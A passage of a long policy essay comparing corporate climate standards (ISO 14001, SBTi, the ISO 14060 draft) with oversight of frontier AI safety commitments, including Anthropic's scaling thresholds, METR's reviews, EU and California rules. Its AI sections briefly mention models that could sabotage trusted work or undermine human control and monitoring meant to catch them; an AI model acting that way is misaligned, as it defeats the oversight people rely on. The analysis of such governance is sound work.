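- **Supply contracts and public tenders.** A buyer can ask for an ISO 14001 certificate in one line, without having to judge each supplier's environmental work itself. SBTi benefits from the same mechanism. The energy company Ørsted, for example, asks its suppliers to set SBTi targets.
- **Existing certifiers.** ISO 14001 fits together with ISO 9001 on quality management and ISO 45001 on health and safety at work. A factory that already pays an auditor for one can add another without learning a new system.
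- **Schemes that build on it.** The EU's own environmental management scheme, EMAS, includes all the requirements of ISO 14001 and adds stricter ones, such as a public environmental statement.

ISO 14060 could use the same channels, but the draft allows companies to check themselves, so a buyer that wanted an independent check would have to ask for it in the contract.

ISO 14060 still shouldn't be expected to reach 670,000 users, because its draft would be much harder to meet than ISO 14001. ISO 14001 requires an organization to set environmental objectives, assign responsibilities and review its progress, but it doesn't limit how much the organization may emit. The furniture maker could meet it whether it emitted 1,000 tonnes or 80. The draft of ISO 14060 would hold the company to a carbon budget.

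### Why a simple comparison misleads

SBTi's *The impact of setting science-based targets on businesses* reports that 86% of surveyed companies said setting targets had helped them decarbonize faster. SBTi also cites several studies in which companies with targets cut their emissions more than others did. The survey is weak evidence, since few managers would tell the organization that validated their target that it had not helped. The comparisons are better evidence, but companies that were already cutting their emissions may be more likely to set targets.

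Suppose the furniture maker was cutting its emissions by 4% a year before it joined SBTi and cuts them by 5% a year afterward, while a competitor without a target cuts its own by 1% a year. The difference between the two companies is four percentage points a year, but the target can account for only one of those points, and perhaps none.

Researchers usually try to solve this by pairing each company that joined with a similar company that did not. They then compare how emissions in the two groups changed from before the joining date to after it. This comparison, called difference-in-differences, gives the right answer only if emissions in both groups would have followed the same trend without the targets. Researchers cannot observe that directly, but they can check whether the trends matched in the years before joining.

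### What happens after SBTi validates a target

*The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (Sun, Jia and Oliva, 2025) matched companies with SBTi targets to companies without them on revenue, number of employees, profit margin, environmental rating and emissions in the year before validation. It drew both groups from 4,163 listed companies outside the financial sector that disclose their Scope 1 and 2 emissions. The final sample had 377 companies of each kind, from 43 countries, with data from 2011 to 2021.

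In the simplest version of the analysis, adopting a target lowered a company's emissions by about 10%, which was statistically significant. Controlling for changes in size, profit margin and environmental rating reduced the estimate to 8.5%, just short of significance. The margin of error runs from roughly zero to a cut of 16%, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a fairly large one. With a stricter form of matching, which left only 172 companies with targets, the estimate was 9% and significant again.

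The estimated effect also grows over time, reaching 52% five years after validation, but only six companies in the sample had held a target for that long. Most of the others adopted theirs in 2020 or 2021, so their data end within about a year of validation, which is too soon to see much effect. A furniture maker whose boiler lasts until 2033, for example, might have a sound plan but no emissions cuts yet.

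The study covers only Scopes 1 and 2 because few companies reported Scope 3 consistently. This limit would leave out 700 of the furniture maker's 1,000 tonnes of emissions.

Sun and colleagues also found that larger and more profitable companies with better environmental ratings were more likely to adopt a target, and that companies with high emissions were less likely to. After joining, the lowest-emitting fifth of companies in each industry cut their emissions more than the rest did, although this difference disappeared when the researchers looked only at the lowest-emitting tenth. The highest emitters did not measurably improve. The paper cites earlier work by Giesekam and colleagues, which found that companies met many of their targets in the same year that SBTi approved them, so with these targets companies mostly received credit for cuts they had already made.

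*The anatomy of decarbonizing firms* (Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu, 2026), a larger study, uses data on more than 22,000 listed companies from 2014 to 2023. The average company's footprint grew by 6% a year, while the footprint of companies with SBTi-approved targets shrank by 4% a year. However, the study estimates that the target itself led to an extra cut of only 1.26% a year in emissions per unit of revenue. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but most of the ten-percentage-point gap seems to come from which companies join.

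An extra reduction of 1.26% a year is still worthwhile, because over 25 years it would leave a company's emissions intensity 27% lower than it would otherwise have been. However, a 90% cut over the same period requires about 9% a year, so the target would contribute about a seventh of the annual reduction needed. Measuring emissions against revenue can also mislead, as Dietz and Hastreiter point out. If the furniture maker raises its prices by 5% and sells the same number of chairs, its emissions per euro of revenue fall by almost 5% even though it burns as much gas as before.

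*Aligning firms with SDGs and COP30*, by Parveen and Coccorese, reports a much larger difference, with emissions intensity 25–28% lower among SBTi participants. But the participants differed from other companies before they joined, and the paper presents the result as an association rather than an effect.

The evidence is similar for net-zero targets in general, whether or not they have been validated. Dietz and Hastreiter matched companies that had announced such targets with companies that had not, using emissions data on about 1,600 companies and more detailed figures for about 200. They found little sign of large or immediate cuts. Most of their estimates pointed towards lower emissions but were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Companies with targets did improve some of their more demanding management practices, but often began shortly before announcing the target, so the announcement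 may be one step in a change already under way.

The weak results have at least two possible explanations. Some companies may treat the target as publicity. Others may intend to meet it but be waiting for cheaper technology or clearer government policy, which would be rational for the company. The delay harms the climate in both cases.

**Third-party checking seems to make a difference.** Coqueret and colleagues cite Berg and colleagues (2024), who found that the emission cuts among companies with approved targets came mainly from those that had a third party check their carbon accounts. This finding is directly relevant to the self-checking option in the draft of ISO 14060. But it may partly reflect selection, because a company that pays for an outside check is probably more serious about its target to begin with.

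According to Bolton and Kacperczyk (2023), whose work Coqueret and colleagues also summarize, SBTi has had a limited effect on global emissions because the largest emitters either don't take part or choose weaker, intensity-based targets. Even if every member cut its emissions, the total reduction would be small without the largest emitters.

### ISO 14001 and national emissions

ISO announced research linking ISO 14001 to lower emissions on 15 April 2026, the day it launched a new edition of the standard. The study, which covers 83 countries from 1999 to 2022, found that a 1% increase in a country's ISO 14001 certificates was associated with a 0.14% decrease in its greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. If that relationship held for larger changes, doubling the certificates would be associated with a decrease of about 9%.

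ISO's release, *New global research highlights significant environmental benefit of ISO 14001* (PR Newswire, 2026), calls the research preliminary and the result a correlation. EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, also calls the research preliminary, but BriefGlance's headline called the result "proof". The Standards Council of Canada led the study and, as Quality Digest notes, also runs the secretariat of ISO's committee on environmental management. The council therefore has an interest in showing that the committee's best-known standard works, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

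The correlation probably overstates the certificates' effect, as a rough calculation shows. One percent of 670,000 users is 6,700, and 0.14% of the world's annual emissions of about 55 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent is 77 million tonnes. If the certificates caused the whole decrease, each new one would have to save about 11,500 tonnes a year, more than eleven times the furniture maker's total emissions. That is possible for a steelworks or a power station but not for an ordinary factory or office.

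More likely, certificates spread alongside other changes. A country that tightens its environmental laws, builds wind farms and exports to demanding customers will probably gain certificates and lower its emissions per unit of GDP at the same time. The measure is also a poor guide to total emissions, which can rise in a growing economy even as emissions per unit of GDP fall.

*Greener standards, cleaner production* (2025) also associates wider use of ISO 14001 with lower energy intensity, lower emissions and more renewable energy. Its statistical method is designed to reduce the risk of mistaking cause for effect. Together with the Canadian result, this makes the direction of the relationship plausible, but its size is much less certain.

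### Certificates without change

A company can also obtain a certificate and carry on as before, which researchers call decoupling. ISO 14001 makes this possible because auditors mainly examine the management system. The furniture maker could write an environmental policy, appoint a manager and hold the required reviews, but set easy objectives such as using less office paper. An auditor might find every document in order even though the boiler burned as much gas as before. A short visit might also fail to reveal that staff updated the documents only in the weeks before each audit.

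The 2026 edition is meant to make this harder. It requires measurable objectives and, according to BriefGlance, pushes organizations to make improvements that others can verify, not just follow procedures. It still doesn't set an emissions level. BriefGlance's examples of successful use include Shell, which describes its strategy as a path to net zero and has aligned it with the standard. An oil company can align its strategy with ISO 14001 because the standard covers how an organization manages its environmental impact and doesn't restrict what it sells.

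Companies' targets can also be disconnected from what they do. In *Discourse vs emissions*, Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025) used language models to analyse the climate reporting of 828 US-listed companies and found that numerical targets often had little connection with the rest of the text. A net-zero standard that requires budgets and published plans would make such a gap easier to spot, as long as people outside the company read them.

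### What to expect from ISO 14060

ISO 14001's record suggests that ISO can get hundreds of thousands of organizations to adopt a procedure that sounds demanding but is flexible, but it is a poor guide to how many would accept a limit on their emissions. SBTi's record is closer in subject, but an outside body validated all of its targets, and the studies cover companies that joined under its earlier criteria. If many users of ISO 14060 check themselves, their results could easily be worse than SBTi members'.

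Wide uptake could still make up for a weak effect per company. If a standard had 55 times as many users of the same size, and each cut emissions by only a tenth as much, the total reduction would be more than five times as large. This holds only if the standard reduces emissions at all, which decoupling puts in doubt.

ISO could make the question easier to answer by keeping a public register of companies that claim to follow ISO 14060, with the date of each claim and who checked it. Sun and colleagues were able to do their study because SBTi publishes the date it approved each company's targets. With a similar register, researchers could compare companies that hired an outside checker with those that checked themselves. This would give ISO evidence on whether its most disputed choice matters.

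## Who sets the criteria for AI safety commitments today

Before SBTi existed, a company that promised to cut its emissions chose its own criteria and judged its own progress. The leading AI developers still largely do both for their safety commitments. Each publishes a frontier safety framework, a policy describing which dangerous capabilities the company tests for in its most advanced ("frontier") models and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders have begun to examine these frameworks, but some check only whether a framework exists, while others assess whether it is adequate or whether the company followed it.

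### The Seoul commitments

Most developers wrote their frameworks after a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. Other companies joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the companies also agreed to assess risks at every stage of a model's life, set thresholds for unacceptable risk and explain how they would stay below them. If they couldn't reduce the risks enough, they would not develop or deploy the model.

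The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. The UK government announced that 27 countries had agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds, for instance for models that could help build biological or chemical weapons. Two years later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was still using thresholds it had written itself.

### One threshold in detail

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is among the most detailed frameworks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the work people trust them with, and one for automated research.

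The research threshold matters because AI that speeds up AI development could bring on all the other dangers quickly. Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress accelerates dramatically. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest it has sustained without it. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

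Doubling the rate of progress is harder than it sounds, because progress multiplies. In Anthropic's example, the computing power for training triples in a normal year, and algorithms become three times as efficient:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

two normal years in one: 9 × 9 = 81

If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient in a single year, a gain that would normally take three years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' work by a factor of about four to nine to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which faster thinking doesn't supply. In her simple model, research labour and computing power matter equally, so making algorithmic progress three times as fast takes 3² = 9 times as much research labour.

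**The promised response.** When the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development activity and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
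- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- report on all of this, with at least one external reviewer.

This list does not include a pause. In a separate column, Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as making a strong argument that even malicious employees with full access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In an appendix, Anthropic promises that if it is clearly ahead and has evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development until it can make a strong safety argument.

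According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the research organization GovAI, the original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

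That is a serious argument, since a pause by one careful company could leave the field to less careful ones. But the change is hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic made in Seoul, and the signatories had not appointed anyone to rule on such conflicts. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes.

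### Who decides whether Anthropic complies

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development may continue. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

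About once a year, Anthropic hires a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not to judge the results. An external review of a risk report also covers the quality of the reasoning. This review is compulsory if the report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The trust can also request an external review of any risk report, which may be public or private.

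The rules for choosing external reviewers are sensible. A reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice. Anthropic also promises not to restrict what reviewers publish, except for confidential information, but this exception turned out to be large.

### The threshold in November 2026

In its August report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, then spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

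Some press coverage made this estimate sound broader than it was. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the estimate applies to well-defined tasks, which are easier to measure than most real work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

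The threshold, a factor of two, is in the middle of that range, so the measurements alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned towards thinking that the models had not. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the published results that Anthropic had since crossed the threshold.

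Anthropic changed its own position within days. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced the change through the prospectus for the company's stock market listing:

| Date (2026) | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it might "imminently" meet the threshold |
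| 9 November | Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about the company's future progress. It makes sense to let expectations count, because benchmarks show that research has sped up only after the research has happened, and a company that waited for proof would respond too late.

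However, outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and it kept METR from publishing the forecasts. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the evidence behind them.

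It is also unclear whether the rule on compulsory external review applies yet. Unless the trust requests a review, the rule covers only reports on a *model* that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has said that its progress crossed the threshold, while its newest model probably did not, so read literally, the rule might not yet apply to anything the company has released. This makes little practical difference while Anthropic invites reviewers voluntarily, but it could matter if the company stopped and the trust did not request a review.

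On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, a step that its list of responses had not called for (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). A company may thus be willing to do more than its framework requires, but outsiders can't hold it to the extra part.

### METR and other private assessors

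METR is the closest thing AI has to an independent verifier. According to its website, it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. It mainly judges whether a company's case for safety is adequate. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the wording of its questions.

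METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, only free use of its models. But METR depends on developers for access, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an October review of another part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions, and that they changed minor wording and some of their methodology but none of their conclusions.

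Access has since improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Shortly before the announcement, it signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic still decides whom to invite, much as a manufacturer chooses its own emissions verifier.

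Unlike an emissions verifier, METR has no standard to check against. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about safety, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A verifier can recalculate the furniture maker's 1,000-tonne footprint from gas bills and suppliers' data, but METR had to decide for itself which measurements were relevant and how much weight to give them.

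The Frontier Model Forum writes guidance but doesn't assess companies against it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 as an industry body for sharing safety practices, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes reports on subjects such as setting thresholds and testing for dangerous capabilities. Its members know the technical problems better than almost anyone, but they would also have to follow any strict criteria it wrote.

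The Future of Life Institute, an outside rater and campaign group concerned with extreme risks, asks a panel of experts to grade developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses humans. The panel judges whether policies exist and whether they are adequate, and no company can stop the institute from publishing a bad grade. But the panel works mostly from public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so it can seldom tell whether staff followed a policy.

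### ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in December 2023. It works much like ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management. A company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose suitable controls and audit itself regularly. An accredited body can then certify the company. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

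The auditor checks that the company has a management system and operates it. If Anthropic skipped a risk assessment that its own procedures called for, the auditor could object. But the standard does not specify which capabilities are too dangerous or what a developer must do about them. As with ISO 14001, two developers could both be certified even if only one would delay a dangerous model.

**The European standards** will have more legal weight. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on subjects including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The two bodies missed their deadline of the end of April 2025, and the first draft to reach public consultation,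 on quality management, did so only in October.

A slow standards process can delay the rules that depend on it. The Commission proposed giving companies more time, partly because the standards weren't ready. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 then postponed the duties to December 2027 for some high-risk AI systems and to August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

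These standards would let a checker judge both a company's procedures and some properties of its product. However, the Commission asked for them for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. The standards are not designed to determine whether a general-purpose model could help build a biological weapon or accelerate AI research.

### The EU code of practice and California's SB 53

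For general-purpose models, the EU relies on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with input from companies, academics and civil society. The Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

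A signatory must write a safety framework, give it to the EU's AI Office and submit a report on each new model. It must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator.

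Each company still defines its own levels of acceptable risk, but the AI Office can judge whether those levels are adequate. It has the broadest mandate of the bodies described here because it can also demand documents, test models and investigate whether a company did what it promised. The code is voluntary, but a company that has not signed it, such as Meta, must show in some other way that it meets the underlying legal duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

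The main duties in SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

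The law thus makes a company's own promises enforceable without setting a minimum for them. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic had kept its old pledge to pause, California could have held the company to it, but Anthropic openly withdrew the pledge, so the state can no longer enforce it. A developer that fears penalties also has a reason to promise less or use vaguer words. SB 53 does require developers to describe how they take national and international standards into account, so a formal standard on frontier risks could gain some legal relevance in California without a new law.

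GovAI points out that the companies' frameworks were a foundation for the EU's rules, SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act. Practices that developers invented for themselves have already moved into law without first becoming an ISO standard.

| Source of criteria | Does a policy exist? | Is it adequate? | Did the company follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Anyone can check | Nobody has the task | Nobody has the task |
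| Anthropic's yearly outside check | Taken as given | No | Yes, for the main procedures |
| METR | Yes | Yes, when a developer gives it access | Partly |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | No, it only gives guidance | No |
| AI Safety Index | Yes | Yes, in the opinion of its panel | Seldom |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Only as a management system | Yes, for the management system |
| European standards | Unfinished | For high-risk uses, once finished | For high-risk uses, once finished |
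| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes, the AI Office can judge it | Yes, the AI Office can investigate |
| SB 53 | Yes | No | Yes, the attorney general can sue |

### The proposal for agreed capability limits

None of these sources sets a common limit on how capable a model may become. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limit would rise over time, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each level.

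Such an agreement needs a measure that works for every company's models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model gives the correct words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number and doesn't depend on a list of tasks that models soon master.

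Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Such training could, for example, make a model much better at finding software flaws while barely changing how well it predicts ordinary text.

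Some climate measures, such as emissions per euro of revenue, are also easy to game, but a tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. AI developers don't yet have an equivalent unit for danger, so they would have to agree on what to measure before agreeing on a limit.

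## Whether AI safety criteria should move to formal standards bodies

An attempt to turn frontier safety frameworks into a formal standard began in 2026. According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the US standards developer INCITS invited companies, officials, academics and campaign groups in June to help write a framework for the risks specific to the most advanced models. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, publicly supports the project. INCITS also hosts the US counterpart of the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, so its framework could later become the basis of an international standard, as the British PAS 2060 did for carbon neutrality.

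Researchers disagree about whether safety criteria belong there at all.

### Four answers

**Formal bodies should set the criteria.** In *Standards for AI Governance*, a report for an Oxford research centre, Cihon (2019) bases his argument on companies' incentives. A phone maker gains from following the same network standard as its competitors because its phones can then call theirs, but a polluter has no such incentive to follow a pollution standard unless somebody rewards compliance or punishes violations. Cihon thinks safety standards for AI research resemble pollution standards, so he favours formal bodies whose standards governments and buyers already know how to enforce.

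Cihon's main example is ISO 14001. Certification could cost a company more than $100,000 per facility, yet there were over 360,000 certificates in 2017. He concedes that the standard "has not solved larger environmental challenges". He suggests two standards for AI: a safety procedure that researchers complete before they start work, and a common way to assess what a system can do. For the second, he points to ISO's standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions.

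**Specialist private bodies should set the criteria.** *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a new institution that would write baseline standards for the auditors of AI developers, accredit them and fine them for serious violations. It argues that traditional standards change over years while AI capabilities change within months. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that insurers help write and improve standards, because they have an incentive to balance speed against thoroughness. That incentive is weaker for the worst risks, since an insurer pays only up to the policy limit, however large the losses from a catastrophe.

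Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, defend voluntary standards in general, including ISO's. They compare these standards with government regulation and call them the best available "second-best" option. One problem with regulation is that governments struggle to hire people who can earn up to $800,000 a year straight after a doctorate in AI. Mueller and Yoo admit that industry can capture a standards body, but reply that it captures regulators too. They cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times more informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency than public interest groups did.

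**Regulators should set AI safety criteria.** *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes that a regulator cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs and require developers to hold tradable permits. Developers with good safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. For instance, a run using 100 units of computing power might need 80 permits with strong safeguards and 150 with weak ones. The paper's precedent is the EU's carbon market, where regulators issued too many permits at first, but covered emissions have since fallen by about 47%.

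*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, also argues from climate policy. It notes that voluntary climate commitments have often achieved little and suggests that voluntary commitments may be inadequate for AI too.

**Private criteria should come first, and formal ones later.** Wildeford wrote in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, that voluntary commitments were a better starting point than they seemed, but that stronger measures would soon be necessary. Cihon's report describes how private criteria can become formal standards. An approved outside organization can submit a finished specification to the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, and national bodies vote on it. More than 100 standards had passed this way by 2019.

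Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, work out the division of labour in more detail, based on 50 interviews with standards experts. They want ISO and similar bodies to handle "trailing-edge" issues, where practice is well established, and to leave "leading-edge" ones to quicker partners such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes. For example, ISO might require developers to test a model for a certain risk, while a partner specified and updated the test.

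Cihon draws climate parallels with environmental management and emissions accounting, and Christoph draws one with carbon trading. Roberts and Ziosi studied bias in language models. None of them tested their proposals against corporate net-zero criteria, so any conclusion drawn from SBTi and ISO 14060 is a further inference that they might not accept.

### Speed

ISO launched its net-zero guidelines in November 2022 and put the draft of ISO 14060 to a vote in June 2026, 43 months later. The final standard will take until at least 2027. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, a rate equivalent to more than 100 models in 43 months.

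Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that an ISO standard usually takes 18 to 36 months, and that even the fast-track procedures are slow for AI. Those procedures also allow less scrutiny, which makes capture easier. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) warns that if formal bodies can't speed up, large companies' own practices will become the standard by default. It recommends hybrid processes in which developers improve a text in the open and a formal body ratifies it.

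Counting models exaggerates the problem, however, because many rules don't depend on the model. A duty to report serious incidents would have made as much sense for the models of 2023 as for those of 2026. Tests become outdated much faster. If a committee had chosen a set of hard questions in 2023 to measure dangerous knowledge, models might have answered nearly all of them correctly before national bodies voted on the standard.

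Private criteria can change quickly, and sometimes for the worse. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest AI companies had weakened key commitments. A company that wanted to weaken an ISO standard would have to persuade a committee and win another ballot, so the slower process is an advantage for rules that developers will be tempted to drop.

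This is a problem for anyone who wants to wait until practice converges. A committee recording the best practice of 2024 would have found a pledge to pause in Anthropic's policy, but one that started in late 2026 would not. Convergence also may not last. SBTi, Race to Zero and the ISO guidelines broadly agreed in 2022 on what a company's net-zero target should cover, but by 2026 SBTi had made the net-zero target optional and the ISO draft allowed dates as late as 2070. If developers agree on a good rule now, there is a strong case for formalizing it before they abandon it under competitive pressure.

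### Who would make developers accept a check

CEPA, a think tank, points out that ISO doesn't inspect companies or award certificates. Private firms do both for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets the requirements for those firms. The British accreditation body UKAS approved its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, BSI, only in January 2026, two years after ISO published the standard.

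A formal standard on frontier risks, like the draft of ISO 14060, couldn't require an independent check because of ISO's neutrality principle. A law or a buyer would have to require it. Buyers are effective in climate policy because a large manufacturer can tell thousands of suppliers to get a target validated. Roberts and Ziosi expect this to work less well for AI, because many kinds of customers use the same few models and no single customer has much power over the developer. For example, a hospital that wants one of the best models can't easily threaten to go elsewhere.

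Governments have more leverage, as buyers and as lawmakers. A legislature could cite an ISO standard for the content of a safety report and also require an outsider to check the report. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes how voluntary standards become binding in this way.

The oversight body in *Frontier AI Auditing* would address a different weakness, poor auditing. It could withdraw an auditor's credentials, which ISO can't do. But a private body without legal backing would depend on developers' consent, much as SBTi depends on companies choosing to apply. Losing a few of its thousands of applicants would matter little to SBTi, whereas if Google or OpenAI refused to join an AI scheme, much of the risk would fall outside it.

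An oversight body could also change who chooses and pays the auditors, as the researchers did in the Gujarat experiment. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists pay for public assessments of auditors. These assessments would help expose lenient auditors, but developers could still choose their own. With so few developers, assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would be cheap.

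### Which rules would weaken

The net-zero cases give some idea of which criteria survive the move into ISO.

| Kind of rule | What happened in ISO's process | Probable counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plans, reports and reasons | Hardened: the draft requires a published plan, and claims expire | Safety frameworks and model reports |
| Evidence of some action | Hardened: a carbon neutrality claim now needs an actual cut | Proof that a developer ran the tests it promised |
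| A limit with published figures behind it | Hardened: the draft adds a budget for Scope 1 | None yet |
| A limit that depends on cost or fairness | Weakened: later net-zero dates, and cost can justify residual emissions | Danger thresholds and the duty to pause |

The Scope 1 budget shows that a formal body can agree on a strict limit. But the working group could take its figures from pathways that independent researchers had already published. Nobody has published an equivalent for AI, so committee members would have to negotiate a danger threshold that their own employers would have to obey.

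Some people interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi said that large technology companies influence more than one country's vote in ISO by placing experts in several national committees. Cihon describes Microsoft doing this in the 2000s to get its document format approved. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted well-paid company experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five.

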